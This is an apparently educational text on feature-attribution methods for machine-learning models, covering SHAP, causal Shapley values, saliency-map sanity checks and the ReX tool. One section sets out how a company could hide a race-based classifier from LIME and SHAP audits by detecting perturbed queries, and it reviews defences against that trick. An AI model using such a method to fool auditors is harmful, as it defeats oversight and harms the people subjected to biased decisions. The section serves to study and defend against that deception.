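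The order matters when features interact. Suppose instead that each prior offence adds 2 points, but only for defendants under 25. The average score is now 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, and our defendant scores 10. We expect a score of 5 if we know only her offences, and 4 if we know only her age.

| Order in which we learn the features | Change due to offences | Change due to age |
|---|---|---|
| Offences, then age | 5 − 2 = 3 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
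| Age, then offences | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The two values again add up to the whole difference of 8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Their second property is that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero, and their third is that a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three properties.

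Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 15 features already have 32,768 subsets. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples some of the subsets. For each one it keeps the defendant's own values for the features in the subset, fills in the rest from other people's records, and runs the model on the result. Then it fits a linear model, as LIME does, but gives a subset of s features out of M the weight

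(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the average prediction and the actual one exactly. With these weights and every subset included, the regression returns the Shapley values. LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not.

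Filling in missing values from other people's records treats the features as unrelated. When the features are related, v(S) has several defensible definitions, which can produce different scores.

### Building the deceptive classifier

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier for bail or credit decisions. Regulators may query the classifier and run LIME or SHAP on it, but they cannot look inside. The company therefore combines three components:

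- a biased rule f, which decides by race;
- an innocuous rule ψ, which decides by a feature unrelated to race;
- a detector, which judges whether an input is a real record or an artificial one.

The combined classifier e returns f(x) if the detector classifies x as real and ψ(x) otherwise. The detector is easy to train. The company takes real records, alters copies of them as LIME or SHAP would, labels each record "real" or "altered", and trains a standard learning algorithm on both sets.

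The experiments used three datasets that are common in fairness research. The main one holds records of 6,172 defendants whom the COMPAS system had scored. The second describes 1,994 American communities, with violent crime as the outcome, and the third describes 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. For COMPAS, the innocuous rule used either one or two decoy features.

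When Slack and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on the biased rule alone, both correctly ranked race as the most important feature. On the combined COMPAS classifier, LIME ranked race first for none of the defendants tested. SHAP failed to rank race first for 84% of them with one decoy and 67% with two. In some of these cases race still came second or third, so an auditor who looked beyond the top-ranked feature might have noticed it. The combined classifier made almost exactly the same decisions about real defendants as the biased rule.

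In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results. They also varied the detector's quality, measured by its F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses altered records or raises false alarms. The attack did not fool LIME until the F1 score passed about 0.75, and then LIME failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but got worse only gradually, and fooling it completely took a very accurate detector. This may be because SHAP keeps many of the defendant's own values in its samples, so the detector mistakes some samples for real records and the classifier applies the racial rule to them.

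### Interventions where nobody uses the model

LIME and SHAP both set a model's inputs to chosen values and record what happens to the output. Under Janzing and colleagues' argument, this is a causal intervention on the model. On most of the artificial records, the decoy does determine the output and race has no effect, so the resulting scores are not simply false.

No court will submit the altered records that LIME and SHAP use to test a model. Random noise can give a defendant 2.6 prior offences, and mixing values from different people can produce a 19-year-old who has served a 20-year sentence. Chauhan and colleagues plotted real COMPAS records alongside the copies that LIME makes from them, and the two groups are clearly distinguishable. An auditor who concludes from the altered records that race plays no part in decisions about defendants is generalising to the real records on which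 courts use the model.

This can mislead an auditor even when nobody intends to deceive. Training rewards a model for good predictions on realistic records and barely constrains its outputs on impossible ones. Those outputs may be accidents of the learning algorithm, but the regression still includes them.

### Why some questions are beyond SHAP

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) describes a limit that applies even when the model wasn't built to deceive and the scores are calculated exactly. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, which for SHAP is the average prediction. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, each score for the combined model is the sum of the matching scores for the other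 two. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is often used to make heatmaps for images.

Suppose that a risk score depends only on age, the average score is 4, and a defendant aged 30 scores 6. By completeness, SHAP attributes the whole difference to age, which gets +2. The defendant asks whether she will score lower next year. In one model the score falls steadily with age, so she will. In another it has a small bump just after 30, so she will score higher at 31. If both models give 6 at age 30 and average 4 overall, SHAP gives age +2 in both, so that number can't answer her question. Adding features doesn't help. When a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, linearity means that SHAP treats each curve separately, so every feature has the same problem.

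Someone might use the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves close to the case, such as whether a slightly higher value would raise the output. Their accuracy can be measured by adding the share of correct answers when the true answer is yes to the share when it is no. A coin toss gets half of each right, for a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

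The theorem has two conditions. First, the possible models must be flexible enough that their behaviour near the case doesn't determine their behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. If a linear model gives a defendant 6 points for being 3 offences above the average, each offence must be worth 2. Second, the baseline must depend on inputs outside the neighbourhood. The theorem therefore doesn't cover LIME, which fits its line to the neighbourhood itself. How good that line is depends on the width σ and the sampled copies.

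The theorem shows that such scores can fail to beat guessing, and that a score alone does not reveal when this has happened. It does not show that they fail for every model, but it does cover some of the questions people most want explanations to answer, including which changes would reverse a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the 30-year-old, that means changing the age to 31 and checking the model's output.

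### Defences

The obvious fix is to sample more realistic inputs. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) compares the attack to Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. If the explainer's samples look like real records, a detector cannot pick them out, and the company must either let the explanation reveal the racial rule or stop using the rule. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), still traces the attack to unrealistic queries and recommends the same fix.

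Sampling realistic records makes explanations harder to fool, but it may also change what their scores measure. In such records, race is correlated with other features, such as the number of recorded arrests, so a sampler that preserves these correlations can no longer vary race by itself. The resulting explanation may then attribute the effect of arrests to race even if the model never reads the race column, much as the ignored input in Janzing and colleagues' example predicted the output perfectly. Sarpong and Commey note that filling in missing features independently and filling them in realistically give the same scores only when the features are independent.

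Another approach is to detect the deception. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) look for outputs that are unusual compared with the model's outputs for similar records. A classifier that switches rules between real and artificial inputs should produce many of these. Their procedure detected the attack on several datasets, and a second procedure made the explanations more accurate during the attack. They note that the extra queries can be expensive when a company charges for access and, citing earlier work, that deception is hard to detect if the company manipulates explanations only occasionally.

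Chauhan and colleagues combined the tools by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination resisted the attack until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, as LIME does, and its resistance then declined slowly, as SHAP's does. They tested this apparent advantage over both tools only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. A company that knew about the combination would train a detector to fool it, and Chauhan and colleagues say they cannot compare it fairly with the original tools without testing it against such a detector. They also did not check whether it explains ordinary models as well as LIME and SHAP do.

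Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, are more pessimistic. They hold that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because fair reasoning depends on what happens under interventions, and observational data cannot settle that without causal assumptions. This seems too strong as a claim about the model alone, since an auditor who can submit inputs can perform the interventions herself. She cannot try every input, however, and may miss the places where the model uses race, so her tests can still be useful but cannot certify that the model reasons fairly.

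Even a simple table of the COMPAS classifier's decisions about real defendants would have exposed it, because it decides by race on real records and the table would split along racial lines. Such a table would be less conclusive against a classifier that gave race only some weight, since a racial gap could then come from arrests or other features related to race. The auditor would then take real records, change only the race entry and see which decisions change. Many of the altered records would look ordinary, so a detector would find them hard to recognise as altered.

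### What the scores do support

An auditor can learn more from a large score for race than from a small one. If SHAP fills in missing values independently and calculates exactly, a feature that the model never reads gets a score of zero, so a nonzero score shows that the feature changes the output on at least some of the inputs tried. A score near zero shows much less, since the effects may cancel out or occur only on inputs that the tool did not try. These tools can therefore give an auditor reason to suspect discrimination, but they can't rule it out.

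The scores also describe the model, not the world. Suppose one column of a dataset holds a patient's blood pressure as reported by a device whose error drifts from day to day, and a second column records the drift. A good model subtracts the drift from the reading. LIME and SHAP will both give the drift weight, although it has nothing to do with anyone's health. *Explainable AI needs formalization* counts this as a fault in the methods, because users may take the drift for a sign of disease. But the weight is correct as a description of the model, which needs the drift to get the right answer.

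Exact feature rankings are less trustworthy than large differences between scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the instability comes from random sampling, and *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* offers tests that show when the top few places are correct with high probability. More sampling will not help if two features carry nearly the same information. Their order is then effectively random, according to Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *The Attribution Impossibility*, who propose averaging over an ensemble. On COMPAS data, then, whether race ranks just above or just below a close proxy may mean very little.

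The scores work best as leads to investigate by other means. "Posting" was a good lead because a person could see at once that the word had nothing to do with religion, then check the training messages to find out why it mattered. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who had posted often in the original newsgroups.

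## Shapley values with and without a causal graph

A Shapley value depends on v(S), the model's expected output when we know only the features in S. But a model that takes an income and a balance cannot run on an income alone. We have to substitute something for the missing balance, and the Shapley formula doesn't specify what. Sarpong and Commey describe this choice as often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution. For the refused loan applicant, it determines whether her income or her balance is identified as the main reason for the refusal.

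### Three value functions

Let x_S be the applicant's own values for the features in S, and let X_R be the remaining features, which vary from person to person. Researchers use three main definitions of v(S). Each averages the model's output f over values of X_R drawn from a different population.

- The marginal value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. It draws the absent features from everybody, whatever their values for the known ones.
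- The conditional value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It draws them only from people who share the applicant's known values.
- The causal value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. It draws them from the population as it would be if someone set the known features to the applicant's values.

The causal version requires a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

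### Sharing out the refused loan

The bank's model scores applicants as income + 5 × balance, both in thousands of dollars. Our applicant has an income of 75 and a balance of 25, so she scores 200. Suppose that incomes average 90 with a standard deviation of 20, and that balances equal 0.3 × income plus other factors, which average 3 with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose also that everything follows a normal distribution. The average balance is then 0.3 × 90 + 3 = 30, and the average score is 90 + 5 × 30 = 240. The applicant is 40 points below average, and the Shapley values divide those 40 points between her income and her balance.

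All the definitions give 240 when we know nothing about her and 200 when we know both features. They give different values when we know only one.

For **marginal** Shapley values, if we know only her income, we assume an average balance, so v(income) = 75 + 5 × 30 = 225. If we know only her balance, we assume an average income, so v(balance) = 90 + 5 × 25 = 215.

**Conditional.** People who earn 75 have an average balance of 0.3 × 75 + 3 = 25.5, so v(income) = 75 + 5 × 25.5 = 202.5. For v(balance), we need the average income of people with a balance of 25. The standard deviation of balances is √(0.3² × 20² + 8²) = 10, so average income rises by 0.3 × 20² / 10² = 1.2 for each unit of balance. A balance of 25 is 5 below the mean, so the expected income is 6 below its mean, or 84, and v(balance) = 84 + 5 × 25 = 209.

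With causal Shapley values, if income affects balance, setting everyone's income to 75 lowers the average balance to 25.5, so v(income) is again 202.5. Setting everyone's balance to 25 does not change their incomes, so v(balance) is 215.

Salary and savings may be linked only by a common cause. For example, family wealth might raise both, with neither affecting the other. Setting one then leaves the other at its average, so the causal Shapley values are 225 and 215, the same as in the marginal case.

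A feature's Shapley value is the average of its contribution when we learn it first and its contribution when we learn it last. If income affects balance, income contributes 202.5 − 240 = −37.5 when we learn it first and 200 − 215 = −15 when we learn it last, for an average of −26.25. We calculate the other entries the same way.

| Value function | v(income) | v(balance) | Income's share | Balance's share |
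|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 225 | 215 | −15 | −25 |
| Conditional | 202.5 | 209 | −23.25 | −16.75 |
| Causal, income affects balance | 202.5 | 215 | −26.25 | −13.75 |
| Causal, common cause only | 225 | 215 | −15 | −25 |

Her low income is the main reason for her low score if income affects balance, but her low balance is the main reason if a common cause affects both. Both graphs can produce exactly the same records, with the same averages, spreads and correlation of 0.6, so the bank can't learn which is right by collecting more such records. A graph in which balances affect incomes also fits, and it would give shares of −12 and −28. To choose between the graphs, the bank needs either to experiment with people's pay or to use knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that people save out of their salaries.

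### The case for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Their software approximated it with the marginal value function because the conditional one is hard to compute, and other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that these improvements made SHAP worse because the marginal function was the right definition.

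The main example is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, with data in which the two inputs are always equal. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. Conditional Shapley values assign 1/4 to each input, although the model never uses the second. Marginal Shapley values assign the full 1/2 to the first input and nothing to the second.

They also compared the two definitions on linear models, where they took the right answer to be a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Marginal values came much closer to that answer. This is a weaker argument for marginal values than the ignored input, because that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the test was almost certain to favor them.

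*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) explains where the unearned credit comes from, and the loan figures illustrate it. The conditional v(income) of 202.5 is correct if income affects balance, and the conditional v(balance) of 209 would be correct if balance affected income. Conditional Shapley values use both, as if a pay cut would shrink her savings and a withdrawal would also shrink her pay. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it on correlated features. It gives the right causal answer only when two features affect each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may.

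Marginal values depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs, which is the weakness the deceptive COMPAS classifier exploited. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem with at least partial remedies. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023), which two of Janzing's co-authors helped write, proposes one. It keeps the intervention but averages only over inputs that resemble real data, so a company can no longer change the explanation by changing the model's behaviour on other inputs. The drawback is that the ignored input in the example gets 1/4 again, because the two inputs agree in every realistic case.

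### The case for a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree that v(S) should describe an intervention, but they ask what would happen if the person's actual salary were different, which would change her savings too. Janzing and colleagues change only the numbers that go into the model, and typing a different salary into the form has no effect on the balance field. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values ignore root causes that work through other features.

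Their method also splits each share into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when a feature takes its value and the absent features keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the distribution of the absent features shifts in response. Of income's −26.25 points, −15 are direct and −11.25 come from the effect of a low salary on savings.

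Janzing and colleagues explain the program alone, whereas Heskes and colleagues explain the program together with the people whose details it uses. Both can be right because these are different systems. A developer who wants to check the bank's formula should use −15 and −25, which don't require a causal graph. An applicant who suspects that the bank refused her because of her low pay will find −26.25 more useful, provided that income really does affect balance.

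An auditor who confuses the two questions can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the bank's model ignored income and scored applicants as 5 × balance. Income would still get a causal share of −11.25, all of it indirect. That would be a false alarm for someone checking whether the model uses the income column, but useful to someone who worries that it penalises low earners through their savings. Janzing and Blöbaum evidently see a place for both questions, since they helped write a 2022 paper on do-Shapley, a method that uses a causal model of the world to attribute effects in it.

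### Asymmetric values

A year before Heskes and colleagues, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed another way to use causal knowledge. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the loan example, income always comes first, so it gets −37.5. Balance gets only −2.5 because her balance of 25 is almost exactly what people with her income have.

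Heskes and colleagues think this may suit events with a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the root cause. But they show that asymmetric values can change sharply when someone adds an arrow that has no effect. For example, a model might output 1 when two unrelated yes-or-no inputs differ and 0 when they match. When the output is 1, each input gets 1/4. If an analyst adds an arrow from the first input to the second with a causal strength of zero, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

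Asymmetric Shapley values also give the same result whether two features share a common cause or influence each other, if neither comes first in the causal order. When the features share a common cause, these values can therefore give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use and that doesn't affect any feature it does use.

### Bike hire in Washington

Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues require only a partial causal order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the features within each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. The software estimates the rest from the data, assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution.

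One experiment compared marginal and causal Shapley values on records of daily bike hire in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The model had seven features: the number of days since the start, which represented the long-term trend, two variables for the time of year, and four for the weather. The assumed causal order was the trend, then the season, then the weather. Marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, while causal values gave the season much more credit for busy summers and quiet winters.

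On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires. Marginal values explain both predictions in much the same way. Causal values divide the credit between season and temperature differently on the two days, because 13°C is cold for October but warm for December. Asymmetric values give nearly all the credit to the season.

Heskes and colleagues defend the causal explanation as the most natural of the three. They had no correct answer to compare it with, and they left it to later user studies to test whether it helps anyone. The causal order is certain here because the weather cannot change the date, but it is less often certain in lending.

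### Learning the graph from data

Data can sometimes reveal part of a causal graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use this to spare the analyst from supplying one. Their method has four steps:

1. An algorithm called PC starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link when a test finds the two independent once certain other variables are held fixed, and then works out the direction of some of the remaining links.
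2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each link by regression.
3. The method calculates causal Shapley values, and multiplies each feature's contribution by that feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

In a synthetic test, smoking and stress each increased lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee had no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. Ng and colleagues count the zero as correct, which is right as a statement about cancer. But step 3 gives zero to any feature without a causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it heavily, so an auditor checking whether the model used coffee would get the wrong answer.

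On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in the order each method ranked them and measured how well the model predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUC of 0.8594, against 0.8589 for the next-best method. For colorectal cancer, it reached 0.6271, against 0.6263. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and predicting well doesn't show that the features are causes.

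The method also assumes that no hidden variable, such as family wealth in the loan example, affects the data. Even without hidden variables, PC would link income and balance but could not determine the direction of the arrow between them.

### Learning the effects directly

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, leave the model out altogether. They ask how much the real outcome Y would change, on average, if someone moved a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above:

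τ_i = ( E[Y | do(X_i = +1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)] ) / σ_Y,

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a bank, Y would be repayment and not the model's score.

FADO is a neural network that estimates τ for every feature in a table at once. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on artificial tables from 11 families of structural causal models. They wrote the models' equations, so they could compute the true effects and train the network to predict them from the table alone.

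FADO was tested on new systems of the same kinds by measuring the correlation between estimated and true effects. In linear systems with five features and non-normal noise, FADO reached 0.98 and SHAP 0.51. LiNGAM, an older method designed for this case, reached 1.00. Non-normal noise leaves patterns in the data that reveal the direction of a causal arrow. With normal noise these patterns disappear, and FADO's correlation fell to 0.79. With hidden common causes it was 0.83.

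FADO also matched the true effects better than causal Shapley values did, even though the causal Shapley values were computed using the true equations. This is only weak evidence against causal Shapley values, because they divide up a single prediction and are not designed to estimate τ.

Flaxman and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, FADO's estimate is an average over all the causal models that could have produced the table. When two graphs fit the data equally well, the weight of each depends on how common it was in training. For records like the bank's, FADO would therefore blend the answers for the different graphs. The user no longer has to choose a graph, but the result depends on the designers' choice of training examples.

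FADO did badly in a test on data from a real marketing experiment, in which a retailer emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added decoy features to the data, including a noisy copy of the outcome, which cannot have caused the visits. SHAP ranked this copy as the most important feature. FADO estimated the copy's effect at 1.03, when it should have been near zero, and the email's effect at −0.01, below the effect measured in the experiment.

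FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials without decoys, where its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured treatment effects. CausalPFN, a network built to estimate the effect of one chosen treatment, reached 0.96. These trials are an easy case, though, because random assignment removes confounding, so simply comparing the treated and untreated groups already gives the causal effect.

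## Image classifiers: heatmaps and sets of pixels that cause a label

An image classifier may take 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels as input. Hardly any single pixel matters, whereas a loan applicant's income means something by itself and a score for it can be informative. Explanations of image labels therefore pick out regions. A heatmap colours every pixel by a score, which most tools calculate from the network's gradients. Another approach searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label, and tests that set on the network.

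### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A classifier gives every possible label a score S and outputs the label with the highest one. The simplest heatmap is the gradient of S at the image x,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

It contains one number per pixel, which states how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

A gradient can miss an important input when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises point for point with an input until both reach 4, and then stays at 4. If the input is 10, the gradient is zero, yet setting the input to 0 would cost 4 points. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the real one:

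IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first 40% of the way from 0 to 10 and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.4, so the input gets 10 × 0.4 = 4 points, the amount it adds to the output.

Grad-CAM uses the network's internals. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids A¹, A², and so on, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over the cells of each grid to get a weight α_k, and computes ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, such as a patch of colour over a bird. Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures. It computes a gradient but discards negative values wherever the backward calculation passes a ReLU unit. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by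 the sharp one.

Sarpong and Commey class all gradient methods as associational unless further assumptions hold about how the data arose. That is right for claims about the world, but for claims about the model, a plain gradient is the limit of an intervention, because it gives the effect of a tiny change to one pixel while the others stay the same. However, someone who sees a bird highlighted in a heatmap usually concludes that the network needs the bird to produce its label, and the gradient calculation doesn't test this by removing the bird.

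### The sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on the trained network at all. They replaced the learned weights of a network called Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down to the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and measured its similarity to the original, using the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and two standard measures of image similarity. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

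Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

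In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits.

In a single-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the heatmap traces edges even when the weights are random. Integrated gradients also multiplies by x_i − x̄_i, which leaves a black background at zero whatever the network computes. An ordinary edge detector produces similar images without using a network, and a viewer can easily mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network relies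 on it.

### Objections to the test

Some results depend on how the test is run. Integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs, because they carry meaning in that method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found a rank correlation near zero once the last layer was random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. If a photograph shows one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and then two correct heatmaps would look alike. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on. They therefore built tasks in which the correct label depended on only part of the image. In one, each input paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only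 the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. The method therefore responds to training on some tasks, but a map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything is still of little use to someone debugging a classifier on ordinary photographs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, noticed that guided backpropagation beats plain and integrated gradients on a different test. They blurred the patches that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's score dropped. They give two reasons for the conflict:

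- Random noise gets an excellent result on the randomization test, because two noisy maps are never similar. The test therefore favours noisy methods.
- Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake behind a fish, nothing above them can, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a heatmap but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their point about intact layers is only a partial defense of guided backpropagation, because its maps also stayed the same when every layer was random.

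Researchers still use the randomization test. A systematic review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), lists it among the metrics for fidelity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" because of its known weaknesses. SplitLRP, one of the methods in that paper, gave maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after the last three layers were randomized. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that the test's result can depend on how similarity is measured. After full randomization, one heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth barely more than expected by chance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the heatmaps, and can distinguish trained from random networks even when their heatmaps look alike. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied the test to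 a weather model, using five random versions of the network to check integrated gradients.

### Actual causes

Passing the test shows that the weights affect the heatmap, not that the highlighted pixels caused the label. Under the "but for" test, pixels caused the label if the network would not have given it without them. This can miss causes when either of two regions is enough to produce the label. Suppose a photograph shows two starfish, and the network outputs "starfish" whenever at least one of them is uncovered. Covering either one alone doesn't change the label, so the "but for" test counts neither starfish as a cause.

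Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, to handle such cases. Halpern revised their definition in 2015. In a causal model M with outside factors u, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** Both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ, where ⊨ means that the statement is true in that setting.
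- **AC2.** For some other value x′, and some set W of other variables held at their actual values w, the outcome disappears: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The set W may be empty.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it would meet AC2.

Here X can be several variables. L = 1 and R = 1 represent the two uncovered starfish. Changing both to 0 removes the label, but changing only one does not, so the cause is L = 1 and R = 1 together, and each starfish is part of it. The original 2005 definition also allowed W to take values other than its actual ones, within limits, and under it each starfish is a cause by itself.

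A loan example shows why the definition includes W. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have refused her without checking it. So neither her gender nor her credit is a "but for" cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan had she been a man, so her gender is an actual cause of the refusal and her credit is not.

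Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree, called responsibility. A variable's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. The label depends on the left starfish only if the right one is covered, so k = 1 and the left starfish's responsibility is 1/2. With five starfish, it would be 1/5.

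Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what the person asking already knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that would be enough to bring about the outcome in every situation the person considers possible where the fact holds. It must contain nothing unnecessary, and the person must not already know it.

### How ReX finds enough pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory in a tool called ReX. The causal model has one variable per pixel, equal to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, and an output O that equals 1 if the network still gives the original label. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces O = 1 when ReX masks all the others. Chockler and colleagues consider only this masked image, whereas Halpern and Pearl consider many situations.

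They proved that their definition matches Halpern's when the starting point is the fully masked image instead of the original, provided that the masked image does not already get the label. The absence of the explanation's pixels is then an actual cause of the missing label. In the example with two starfish, either starfish is an explanation by itself, although the cause of the label in the original photograph is both together.

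Finding exact explanations is intractable, since n pixels have 2ⁿ subsets. ReX approximates them in five steps:

1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in every combination, and runs the network on each result.
2. It scores each rectangle by the smallest set of rectangles that keeps the label. A rectangle that suffices alone scores 1, and, in the worked figures of *You Only Explain Once* (2023), each member of a set of five scores 1/5.
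3. It cuts promising rectangles into four again and repeats the process, leaving any others that the label needs visible. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces score the same.
4. It starts again from 20 different random cuts and averages the scores into a map.
5. It masks the whole image and uncovers pixels from the highest score down until the network gives the original label.

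In one photograph, a person stands in front of a bus, and the network ResNet50 still labels the image "bus". The heatmap has a peak on either side of the person, and the rear tyre alone is sufficient for that label.

ReX only submits images and reads the labels the network returns, whereas Grad-CAM uses the network's activations and gradients. ReX still produces a causal claim that it has tested on the network, namely that uncovering these pixels produces the label when everything else is masked. This answers one of Woodward's questions about what would happen if things were different. It doesn't explain how the network gets from a tyre to "bus", or show that the network relied only on the tyre in the full photograph.

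### Results and cost

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on four sets of images and three networks. They ranked pixels by each method's scores and uncovered them in that order until the network gave the original label again. The table shows the average share of the image they had to uncover on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
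|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

Unlike the other methods, ReX searches for small sufficient sets, so its lead is not surprising. Its advantage is less consistent on another measure, which tracks the network's confidence as the top-ranked pixels appear. On all four sets of images, ReX did best with ResNet50, but LIME did best with ViT.

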